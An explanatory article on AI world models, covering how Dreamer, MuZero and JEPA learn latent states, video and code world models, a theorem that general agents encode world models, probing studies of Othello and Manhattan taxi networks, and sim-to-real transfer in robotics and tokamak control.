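Dreamer learns by reconstructing what it observes, but world models can learn in other ways. How a model learns determines what its latent state preserves, and a planner can't recover information that the latent state has lost.

Suppose the camera's pictures include a red warning lamp on the greenhouse boiler. Each picture has 4,096 pixels (64 × 64), and the lamp covers four of them. The lamp is lit in one picture in a thousand, shortly before the boiler fails.

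**Predicting observations.** Training a model to rebuild every picture weakly favours preserving the lamp, even if the lamp has never affected the reward. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a decoder that never draws the lamp lit has a squared error of at most 4 in the pictures where it is lit, which averages 0.004 per picture. Leaves that move in the draught might cause an error of only 0.001 per pixel, but that adds up to about 4 per picture, a thousand times the lamp's average. Training will therefore use the network's limited capacity for the leaves first. Reconstruction weighs a detail by how many pixels it changes and how often, regardless of its importance.

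**Predicting only what planning needs.** DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, has no decoder. Its network turns an observation into a hidden state and then predicts, for several steps ahead, three quantities: the reward, the value, and the move that a search would prefer. Its loss adds up the errors in all three:

L = Σₖ [ℓ(reward, k) + ℓ(value, k) + ℓ(policy, k)], summing over the steps k ahead.

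MuZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible move sequences in this hidden state, and it trains its move predictions to match the results of the search. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, even though AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn their consequences.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this approach a theory in 2020 under the name *value equivalence*. A model with reward rule R̂ and transition rule T̂ is value-equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy π and every value function v in some chosen sets, it gives the same result for a one-step calculation:

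R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′) = R̂(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′)

Many wrong models pass if the sets of policies and value functions are small. Fewer pass as the sets grow, and if the sets contain every policy and every value function, only a model with the true rules passes.

Whether the model learns to represent the lamp depends on the training records. If the boiler has failed often enough for training to link the lamp to the loss, a state with the lamp lit might be worth 60 where an ordinary state is worth 100. A model that ignored the lamp would be wrong by 40 whenever it was lit, and training penalises that error heavily, however few pixels the lamp occupies. MuZero's objective is then better than reconstruction at keeping the lamp in the model. But if an engineer has always repaired the boiler in time, both states are worth 100, and a model in which the lamp never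 lights is value-equivalent to the real greenhouse. If the owner later cancels the engineer's contract, that model cannot represent the warning.

To test which signal teaches Dreamer more, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the third version's latent state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. One likely reason is that every picture provides thousands of numbers to learn from, while a reward may arrive only once an hour. However, *MuDreamer* (2024), which aims to build a Dreamer without reconstruction, points out that rebuilding the pixels requires the hidden state to carry all the information in an observation, including details irrelevant to the task, such as leaves.

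**Predicting abstract representations.** The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a third option in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder processes the part of a video that the model has, another processes the part it lacks, and a predictor tries to get from the first code to the second:

L = ‖P(E(x), a) − Ē(y)‖

Here x is the known part, y the missing part, and a any other input to the predictor, such as an action or the position of the gap. Since the model never has to reproduce y, its codes can leave out whatever it can't predict, such as the exact flutter of each leaf. As with Dreamer's codes, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving everything the same code, and here there is no decoder to prevent it. Many versions avoid this by making Ē a slowly updated copy of E that the loss doesn't adjust directly. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and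 LeCun introduced in 2025, instead adds a penalty that pushes the codes to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

Meta trained the encoder of V-JEPA 2 (2025) on over a million hours of internet video. It then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the results of actions. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has an encoding as close as possible to the photograph's.

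Training a JEPA favours encoding the lamp's state if it helps predict other parts of the video, or if they help predict it. Once lit, the lamp stays lit, so earlier frames help predict later ones. But the time it lights depends on something inside the boiler that the camera can't see, and the training objective doesn't refer to pixels or rewards, so the encoder may leave the lamp out. If it does, the greenhouse has the same code whether the lamp is lit or off, and the planner would treat both states as having reached the goal.

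### Worlds made of video

The most visible world models predict observations and show them to people. An interactive video model generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest input. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model of this kind that creates a landscape from a written description and lets the user walk through it at 24 frames a second. The model stores no three-dimensional map, so when the user returns to a place after a minute, it has to redraw the place from the frames it generated a minute earlier.

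Estimates differ on how long these scenes hold together. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave "a few minutes" for Genie 3, with a visual memory of up to one minute. TechSpot later reported that Google, in a talk at the Game Developers Conference, gave only a few seconds for the first release and around a minute for the improved model.

In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the successor on 27 October, with sound, more natural human movement and control by live text. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, continuous interaction is limited to about a minute. The page also lists shifting or drifting objects, especially in long sessions or after several complicated edits, and difficulty modelling interactions between several independent agents. Genie 4 also cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

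For planning, the kind of input matters as much as the length. Genie 3 accepts movement commands and text that changes the world, such as a request for rain. Its makers note that the agent does not necessarily perform these changes itself. In a robotics demonstration with Genie 4, a language model writes a plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. A caption such as "the arm picks up the cup" already states the outcome, so the video may show what success would look like, but it can't show whether a particular set of motor commands would have dropped the cup.

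World Labs announced *Atlas* on 1 September 2026 and released it on 12 November. It can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video from a few photographs, and its main control is the position and angle of a camera. Moving a camera changes the view and leaves the objects where they are, so this control alone doesn't make Atlas a model of what actions do.

Atlas illustrates how a model fills gaps in its input. From one photograph of a garden, it produced an aerial view in which the garden was accurate and the surroundings were invented. Adding a photograph of the cottage next door corrected the cottage, and a third photograph corrected the main house. World Labs says the model invents less as it receives more images. Invented surroundings are convenient for a film set, but a robot planning a route through the same picture must be able to distinguish the walls that came from a photograph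 from those the model made up.

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 models take two approaches to simulating the world. Joshi (2026) announced the models on 5 November in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, and O’Shei (2026) explains the two approaches in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*. One model, Sim-Bimanual, predicts future frames directly from a robot's controls, which consist of 59 joint values. These controls are an action in the strict sense, because they specify what the robot does but not what happens as a result. In the other, Sim-Transfer, an ordinary physics simulator computes contacts, distances and the outlines of objects, and the neural network only turns them into realistic camera images.

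NVIDIA trained these models partly on their own earlier output. In ordinary training, the models predict each frame from real frames, but in use they predict it from generated ones, so small errors carry into the next prediction. Training on generated frames prepares them for these flawed inputs. O'Shei still considers the physics simulator much more reliable for checking a robot's policy. That seems right for contact and geometry, where the equations are good, but the simulator includes only the objects someone has put into it.

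### Models of terminals and websites

An agent that works in software observes text, which a language model can learn to predict. The model is given the history of commands and results plus the next command, and it learns to predict what the terminal prints. It is trained with the usual language-model loss, −Σ ln p(token | everything before it), where a token is a word or part of a word.

Meta trained its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, on two kinds of record. The first kind, execution traces, listed the values of a Python program's variables after each line ran. Suppose a program sets `prices` to [3, 1], stores a sorted copy as `cheap`, and then adds 2 to `prices`. The model has to predict that `prices` is now [3, 1, 2] and that `cheap` is still [1, 3]. Source code doesn't include these values, so a model trained only on code has to infer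 them. The second kind listed the commands that agents ran in containers and the responses they received.

In Meta's own tests, the model solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when it could generate several candidate fixes and choose among them. It also solved 68.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. These figures measure how well the model writes code and are at best indirect evidence of how accurately it predicts what a computer will do.

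Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld (2026) extends prediction from terminals to websites and other software tools. An agent could use such a model to try a command before running it, or to practise on a shop's website without placing thousands of orders. Prediction is easiest when the history determines the answer, as with the sorted list. If the agent tries to open a configuration file for the first time, the history doesn't contain the answer, so the model can only produce a plausible file. The real computer would print the true contents or report that the file doesn't exist.

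A model that predicts text can also miss a small but important detail, as with the warning lamp. A long installation log may contain 2,000 tokens, of which only one, the number at the end, shows whether the installation worked. A model can predict the other 1,999 correctly but get that one wrong, leading the agent to continue as if the program were installed.

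## Must a capable agent contain a world model, and how accurate is it?

Dreamer and MuZero each have a component that makes predictions, but many other systems learn only which action suits each observation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines could work without any model of the world, because they can keep observing the world itself.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, someone who knows only how it responds to each goal can calculate the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. The agent must therefore contain that information, whatever method was used to build the agent.

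### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the exact state and doesn't randomise, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, completed in order, and alternative sequences can be joined with "or". A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

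For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success only has to be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. This kind of condition is called a *regret bound*. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time.

### Recovering a probability from a choice

Suppose that when the greenhouse is damp, opening the vents gives dry air at the next step with probability 0.3. An outsider doesn't know this number, but can set goals for the agent that controls the greenhouse. The outsider asks it to open the vents on 50 occasions when the air is damp, and offers two ways to succeed:

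- switch on the lamps first, then get dry air at most k times out of 50; or
- switch on the boiler first, then get dry air more than k times.

The opening action serves only to reveal which alternative the agent has chosen. The agent can't change the odds, so it does best to choose the more likely alternative. If k is 14, "at most 14" has probability 0.447 and "more than 14" has probability 0.553, so a perfect agent switches on the boiler. If k is 15, the probabilities are 0.569 and 0.431, so it switches on the lamps. The choice changes at k = 15, and 15 out of 50 is 0.30, the number the outsider wanted.

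An outsider can learn almost as much from a much less reliable agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It must still choose the boiler when k is 13 and the lamps when k is 16, so the outsider's estimate will lie between 0.28 and 0.32. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition rule.

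Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error, where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with fifty attempts has a depth of 101, counting the opening action and two sub-goals for each attempt (opening the vents in damp air, and getting the required result). With P = 0.3 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.42 ÷ 100), or about 0.065. This limit is larger than the error in the example because the proof uses an inequality that holds for many kinds of distribution.

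The limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the depth, so halving it takes goals about four times as long. Long goals require even an unreliable agent to have an accurate model. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy on goals of depth 1,001 must still have a model with an error of at most 0.065.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the boiler fails with probability 0.001 at each step, the limit on the estimate's error at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent could treat failure as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Guaranteeing an estimate within 50% of the true value would require goals of depth about 8,000.

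### How much a narrower agent needs to know

An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. To get dry air at the next step, it only has to know that opening the vents is more likely to work than leaving them shut. The right action is the same whether the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for one-step goals puts no limit on any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so every policy is perfect whatever the probabilities are.

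They also tried the extraction method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. Using goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption, but the method still worked on average. But each agent planned its actions with a model it had learned from its data, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model already known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model forms one.

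Most controllers have a single long-term reward, which puts them between these extremes. Later work has calculated how much the best policy for such a reward reveals about the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions allows 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is best in an equal share of them, so learning which policy is best provides log₂(5²⁰) ≈ 46 bits of information. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits describe it only very roughly. An agent needs a detailed model only if it has to achieve many different goals.

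Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent which adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that includes which variables affect which. Suppose a boiler fault and its warning lamp always appear in the same step. The transition rule gives the probability of each combination but doesn't show whether the fault lights the lamp or the lamp causes the fault. An agent can achieve every goal in the greenhouse as it is without knowing which is true. But if the owner removes the bulb, only an agent that knows the fault lights the lamp can predict that the faults will continue.

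### How far the theorem reaches

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices carry no information. For the vents, with 50 attempts and δ = 0, the error bound grows from 0.065 to about 0.11.

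The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. This is possible because the goals refer to the real state, so the agent can achieve them by moving at random if it makes the right choice at the start, and it may never find out that it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. For example, a greenhouse computer whose goal is 50 days without a pest alarm needs no model of whitefly if the alarm is broken and never sounds. Real training is usually closer to this case, because people can score only what they can measure.

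The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent damage. Killing a tomato plant, for example, can't be undone and so can't be repeated 50 times, as opening the vents can. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about irreversible mistakes, which would be the most useful to predict. It also assumes that the agent is competent at the particular goals used in the proof. An agent that has never had to enter some part of its environment may fail at goals set there, and its policy may contain no accurate information about that part.

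Extracting the world model from an agent is also difficult because there are so many probabilities to estimate. Halving the range of possible values with each question reduces the 50 questions per probability to about six, but if each of GreenLight's 28 variables had only ten possible values, the greenhouse would still have 10²⁸ states. Richens and colleagues hope that better algorithms will make extracted models useful for safety. Their own method works without access to an agent's internal parts.

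Richens and colleagues conclude from the theorem that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. That follows if "general" means near-optimal at goals like the one about the vents. But that goal is close to a direct question about P, so it isn't surprising that a good answer requires knowing P. The result is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, which a regulator can satisfy by doing the same thing in every state. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy encodes the information, but they leave open whether the agent uses it to plan.

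### Othello and Manhattan

Other researchers have looked for models inside networks trained only to predict sequences. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to suggest legal moves. The researchers then trained *probes*, small separate models, to predict what was on each square from the network's internal numbers, and the probes succeeded. When the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different board, the suggested moves changed to fit that board. Many people took this as evidence that learning to predict text can produce a world model.

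In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences that gave the start, the destination and the turns, such as "N, NW, E". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

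Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, as an example from the same study shows. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the position, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different positions can allow the same next move, and the same hundred moves after that, before they differ in which moves are legal.

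Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes two routes that end in different places and checks whether the network detects the continuations that are legal from only one of those places. They also forced detours by replacing some of the networks' chosen turns with random legal ones.

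| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Detours on 1% of turns cut the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were random. This fits the theorem's conclusion about range. Random walks cover more of the city than shortest routes, which follow a small selection of paths, so a network has to learn more of the city to predict random walks.

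The researchers also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map of Manhattan, the resulting map was much closer to the true one, so random errors don't explain the network's map.

The results for Othello were similarly split. The network trained on random legal games did well on both tests, but the one trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that led to the same board as equivalent. Probes and checks for legal moves had shown little difference between the two networks.

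### Is the map wrong, or is the taxi lost?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this account of the random-walks network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked for the map in the network's internal numbers instead of in the routes it produced, and could identify 99.6% of the intersections, each with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network also encoded the streets, they inserted its code for one intersection, supplied a move and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

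In their view, the network goes wrong because it loses track of the taxi's position. It packs the codes for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so many of them overlap. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakens. The code for another intersection can then take over, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Such journeys were rare in training, where rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the test. When the wrong code had taken over, strengthening the signal for the true intersection cut the probability of an illegal move by more than half.

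Their compression test result is the most damaging to the earlier interpretation. In all 146 pairs of routes, the network's internal numbers showed the correct shared intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score therefore depends heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey is, and a low score doesn't prove that the network has confused two places.

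If Beckmann and colleagues are right, this network has mostly correct dynamics and a mistaken value for one variable, which needs a different repair from a false map. But their detailed analysis concerns the best of the three networks, so it gives no reason to think better of the two trained on shortest routes, which also did badly on the distinction test. A passenger also gets just as lost when the driver misjudges the car's position as when the driver has a bad map.

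### Kepler without Newton

Orbits are a harder test, because a model can predict them well without capturing the force that explains them. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's motion from the elliptical shape of its orbit decades before Isaac Newton explained that shape by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

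The researchers then trained the network briefly on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂ ÷ r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law, or something equivalent, should need few examples to predict the forces well, but this one predicted them poorly. A program that searched for a formula to fit its predictions found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search applied to its predictions found Newton's law every time.

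Vafa and colleagues suggest an explanation: a network trained to predict the next move can treat many different boards as one, because its training does little to separate boards that have the same next moves. They tested this on Othello by retraining a network to reproduce the board after each move. The boards it produced were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Treating different boards as one hurts the network's performance on new tasks that depend on their differences, such as counting the pieces.

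The failure with orbits is avoidable. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced it partly to the way the network received positions. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

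Liu and colleagues instead supplied ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training data to keep small errors from building up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did. The restriction suits the physics because two positions a short time apart give a planet's velocity, just as two readings gave the trolley's.

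This shows that an ordinary network can learn the right kind of model. However, the researchers knew which law they were looking for, so they could tell when they had found it. Nobody has an equivalent law for a company or a city. Accuracy on past data can't show which kind of model a network has learned either, because a model based on ellipses and one based on forces both predict an undisturbed orbit. Their predictions should differ when something new happens, such as a passing star pulling a planet off its ellipse.

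### What tests of language models have found

Language models learn from far more varied material than taxi routes, and there is no complete map of what they should know, so researchers test them on small worlds with known rules. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. On the compression test, which used different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, it scored only 0.21, and the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. Those models are now old, and the later findings about taxi routes are a reason not to take a low compression score as proof that a model has no coherent picture of the seats.

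*World Agent* (2026) tests how well eight language models can keep a simulated world running. In one part, a model reads a continuous story and must turn each event into the correct change to a written record of the world, getting causes, timing and simultaneous events right. In the other, it sees only part of the world and must predict what will happen and act towards a goal. Scores fell steadily as the testers removed structure they had built into the world in advance. All eight models were weakest at checking causal relations.

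*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well eleven models predict worlds that contain several agents, and whether better predictions lead to better decisions. Two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each face the same 190 frozen decision points. GPT-5.6 Sol also takes the test with a manual that gives the simulation's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Comparing its results with and without the manual can help show whether it fails because it doesn't know how a world works or because it doesn't apply what it knows.

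An agent that can run programs doesn't have to hold the whole world model in its network. It can store the taxi's position in a file, or write code that checks each turn against a street map. The decline in *World Agent* as structure disappears suggests that such help matters. An explicit record is also easier to correct than a network's internal numbers, but the agent still has to choose what to record.

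## When does what is learned in simulation work in the real world?

Mistakes in a simulator break nothing, and practice is fast. Four thousand simulated robots running at normal speed collect 167 days of practice in an hour. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, adds that a simulator can repeat an experiment exactly, which no real robot can do. Engineers can also stage a rare event, such as a burst tyre, as often as they like. Policies trained in simulation have guided four-legged robots over rough ground and flown drones that beat human champions in races.

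The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance that a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call its size the performance gap and distinguish it from the *reality gap*, the difference between the two environments:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

reality gap (dynamics) = average of D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) )

J is the value of policy π in each environment, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the average is over states and actions that occur in the real system. A simulator that models the physics of snow badly has a reality gap outdoors in winter, but this doesn't affect the performance of a robot that stays in a warehouse. A small performance gap doesn't by itself show that a policy works, since a policy that fails equally badly in simulation and in the real world has a gap of zero.

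### What simulators get wrong

Contact between objects is among the hardest parts of physics to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators usually treat contact as a few points with a simplified friction rule. Most simulators also leave out the robot's battery. Its voltage drops under load and with age, so a real robot may be too weak for a jump that worked in simulation.

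Many simulators model sensor error by adding random noise of a fixed size to each reading, but a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects. Its errors also persist from one frame to the next, so a policy can't remove them by averaging frames.

A simulated motor usually delivers its force at once, but real motors, power electronics and hidden filters in the manufacturer's software all add lag. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels one metre during a 50-millisecond lag.

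People are harder to simulate than any of this. Simulated pedestrians tend to follow preset paths with a few simple reactions, and a policy trained among pedestrians who always step aside may come to depend on them doing so.

### Narrowing the gap

**Fitting the simulator to real data.** Engineers send commands to the real machine, record its motion, replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust the simulator's parameters until the two recordings agree. This is called system identification. A common measure of the disagreement over T steps is

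E = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_sim − s_real ‖²

The method assumes that the equations have the right form and that only one set of parameters fits the recordings. Suppose the trolley on its track speeds up by 1 m/s each second. It could be a 50 kg trolley with a 50-newton motor or a 100 kg trolley with a 100-newton motor, and no recording of the empty trolley can show which. But with a 50 kg load, the first would speed up by 0.5 m/s each second and the second by 0.67 m/s.

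**Varying the parameters at random.** In *domain randomisation*, each training episode draws new values for mass, friction, delay and so on, and the policy has to do well on average across all of them. This assumes that the real world behaves like some version within the range. *World Models* cites a proof that, if it does, transfer can succeed under mild conditions without any real data. But it also points out that randomisation changes the numbers inside a fixed physics engine, so if the engine treats a sponge as rigid, the sponge is rigid in every random version. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 case in which randomising the dynamics of a four-legged robot was not enough. The researchers had to improve their model of the motors first, then randomise only what remained uncertain. Wide ranges can also make a policy overly cautious. For example, a robot trained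 to cope with ice may walk slowly on carpet.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares these two remedies when real trials are limited. Fitting the simulator to a few real runs closed most of the gap, and once any real data was available, training at the fitted values worked better than randomising around them. The comparison used parameters that the data could identify. Training on both masses would still make sense for the trolley with two possible masses.

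**Adding a learned correction.** When the equations themselves are wrong, a network g can learn the difference between the simulator's prediction and the recorded result:

s′ = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

Researchers have used such corrections to account for air forces on a fast quadcopter. A correction works only if the recordings cover the situations the policy will encounter and the error depends on variables in the model. If the trolley weakens as its battery drains but the model has no variable for charge, g can learn only the average shortfall, which is too large for a full battery and too small for an empty one.

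**Reconstructing real scenes.** Software can turn photographs or video of a kitchen into a three-dimensional model, estimate how its parts move and what they weigh, and render it from new angles. This depends on the pictures showing the relevant physical properties. Aljalbout and colleagues note that it is especially hard to infer how something moves if nobody moved it during the recording. For example, a video of a closed cupboard may not show whether it is locked.

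### Controlling a plasma

The best-documented transfer from simulation to a difficult machine was to a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel for fusion research. Magnetic fields in the vessel hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in simulation to shape the plasma in TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center.

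The policy received magnetic flux measurements from 34 wire loops, local magnetic field measurements from 38 probes, and the currents in 19 control coils. None of these inputs measured the plasma's shape directly, but the policy had to use them to set each coil's voltage 10,000 times a second.

The simulator, called FGE, calculated the currents in the coils, the surrounding metal and the plasma, and found the plasma's shape by balancing magnetic force against pressure. It used a few adjustable numbers to describe the plasma's pressure and current distribution, instead of modelling how heat and current spread. The team fitted the simulator's sensor noise, delays and voltage offsets to data from the machine. For each episode, they drew the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution at random from ranges based on past experiments, and did not give the policy these values.

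The equations were still known to describe some regions poorly. If the simulated plasma entered one of these regions, the episode ended with a large penalty, so the policy learned to stay away. The team called this learned-region avoidance. They also used rewards to avoid a hardware fault. The real power supplies could stick at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the team penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to use a higher voltage to move the current through zero.

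Training usually took one to three days on 5,000 copies of the simulator. The trained network then ran on the real machine without further tuning. In a test lasting about a second, the typical error in the plasma's current was 0.62 kiloamperes, within the allowed 5. The plasma's edge was off by 0.75 cm, within the allowed 2 cm. The method for reconstructing the edge is accurate only to about 1 cm, so the 0.75 cm figure is uncertain.

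Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment. Its simulator assumed the plasmas had no pressure, which made the equations easier to solve. Real plasmas always have pressure, but the error evidently didn't matter for this task.

Research on the same machine has since moved towards learned models. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to shut a plasma down safely.

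### Testing robots in generated video

Nobody has a compact set of equations for a robot packing a lunch bag, so researchers simulate tasks like this with video models of the same general kind as Genie and Cosmos. Much of the recent evidence is about using these models to test policies rather than train them. The policy acts in video that the model generates, and a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

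Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that this procedure ranked policies correctly, though the video model reproduced the robot's arm better than the objects it touched. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports a much larger test, with eight versions of a policy, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials. The team also added soft toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects to the simulated scenes, then built the same scenes on real tables. The simulator correctly predicted that the team's best policy would perform worst when it had to handle a new object.

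Three systems use similar tests. *PlayWorld* (2026) learns from a robot that plays with objects unsupervised. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents a model that also learns how attempts fail. *RoboWorld* (2026) recreates the trials behind RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies.

| System | What it compared | Real trials | Correlation of simulated and real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
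| Veo simulator | One policy in several kinds of altered scene | Over 1,600 in the whole study | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with a wide range of success rates | 20 per policy | 0.877 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies | 90 per policy | 0.983 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | RoboArena's ranking | 0.989 |

Even correlations this high don't mean that the simulated success rates are right. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in reality, and 60%, 75% and 90% of the time in a simulator. The correlation is 1, but the simulator triples the worst policy's success rate. With only six policies, a measured correlation of 0.983 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.85. The real success rates are also uncertain, since a rate of 50% measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

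A separate measure shows how well the simulator ranks policies. It compares each policy with those the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, takes the largest difference in real success rate, and averages these differences across all policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports an average of only 0.002 for six policies, so any policies ranked in the wrong order had almost the same real success rate. A ranking this accurate is enough for choosing which policy to develop further, but a customer who wants to know how often the robot drops things needs the actual rate.

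The errors in that rate don't all go the same way. The Veo simulator predicted too little success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) report the opposite, with tasks somewhat easier in the simulator than on the real robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies a cause: when a gripper misses an object, the video may show it picking the object up anyway. The line that best fitted the older models' results was

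predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that succeeded 90% of the time was therefore estimated to succeed about 91% of the time, but one that succeeded 10% of the time was estimated at about 18%. A likely reason is that the training recordings mostly showed successes, a problem that Dreamer 4's designers took care to avoid. The average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points with extra training on what different actions would have caused. The "true" success rates came from a conventional simulator, so the error relative to a real robot is unknown.

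Starting conditions also matter. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, all 20 starting positions for each task came from the simulator's training distribution, where it should be most accurate. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026).

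### Digital twins

A simulator that matches a machine today will become less accurate as the machine's parts wear out. A *digital twin* is a simulator of one particular object, such as a specific engine. Unlike an ordinary simulator, it keeps receiving data from that object and updates itself to match.

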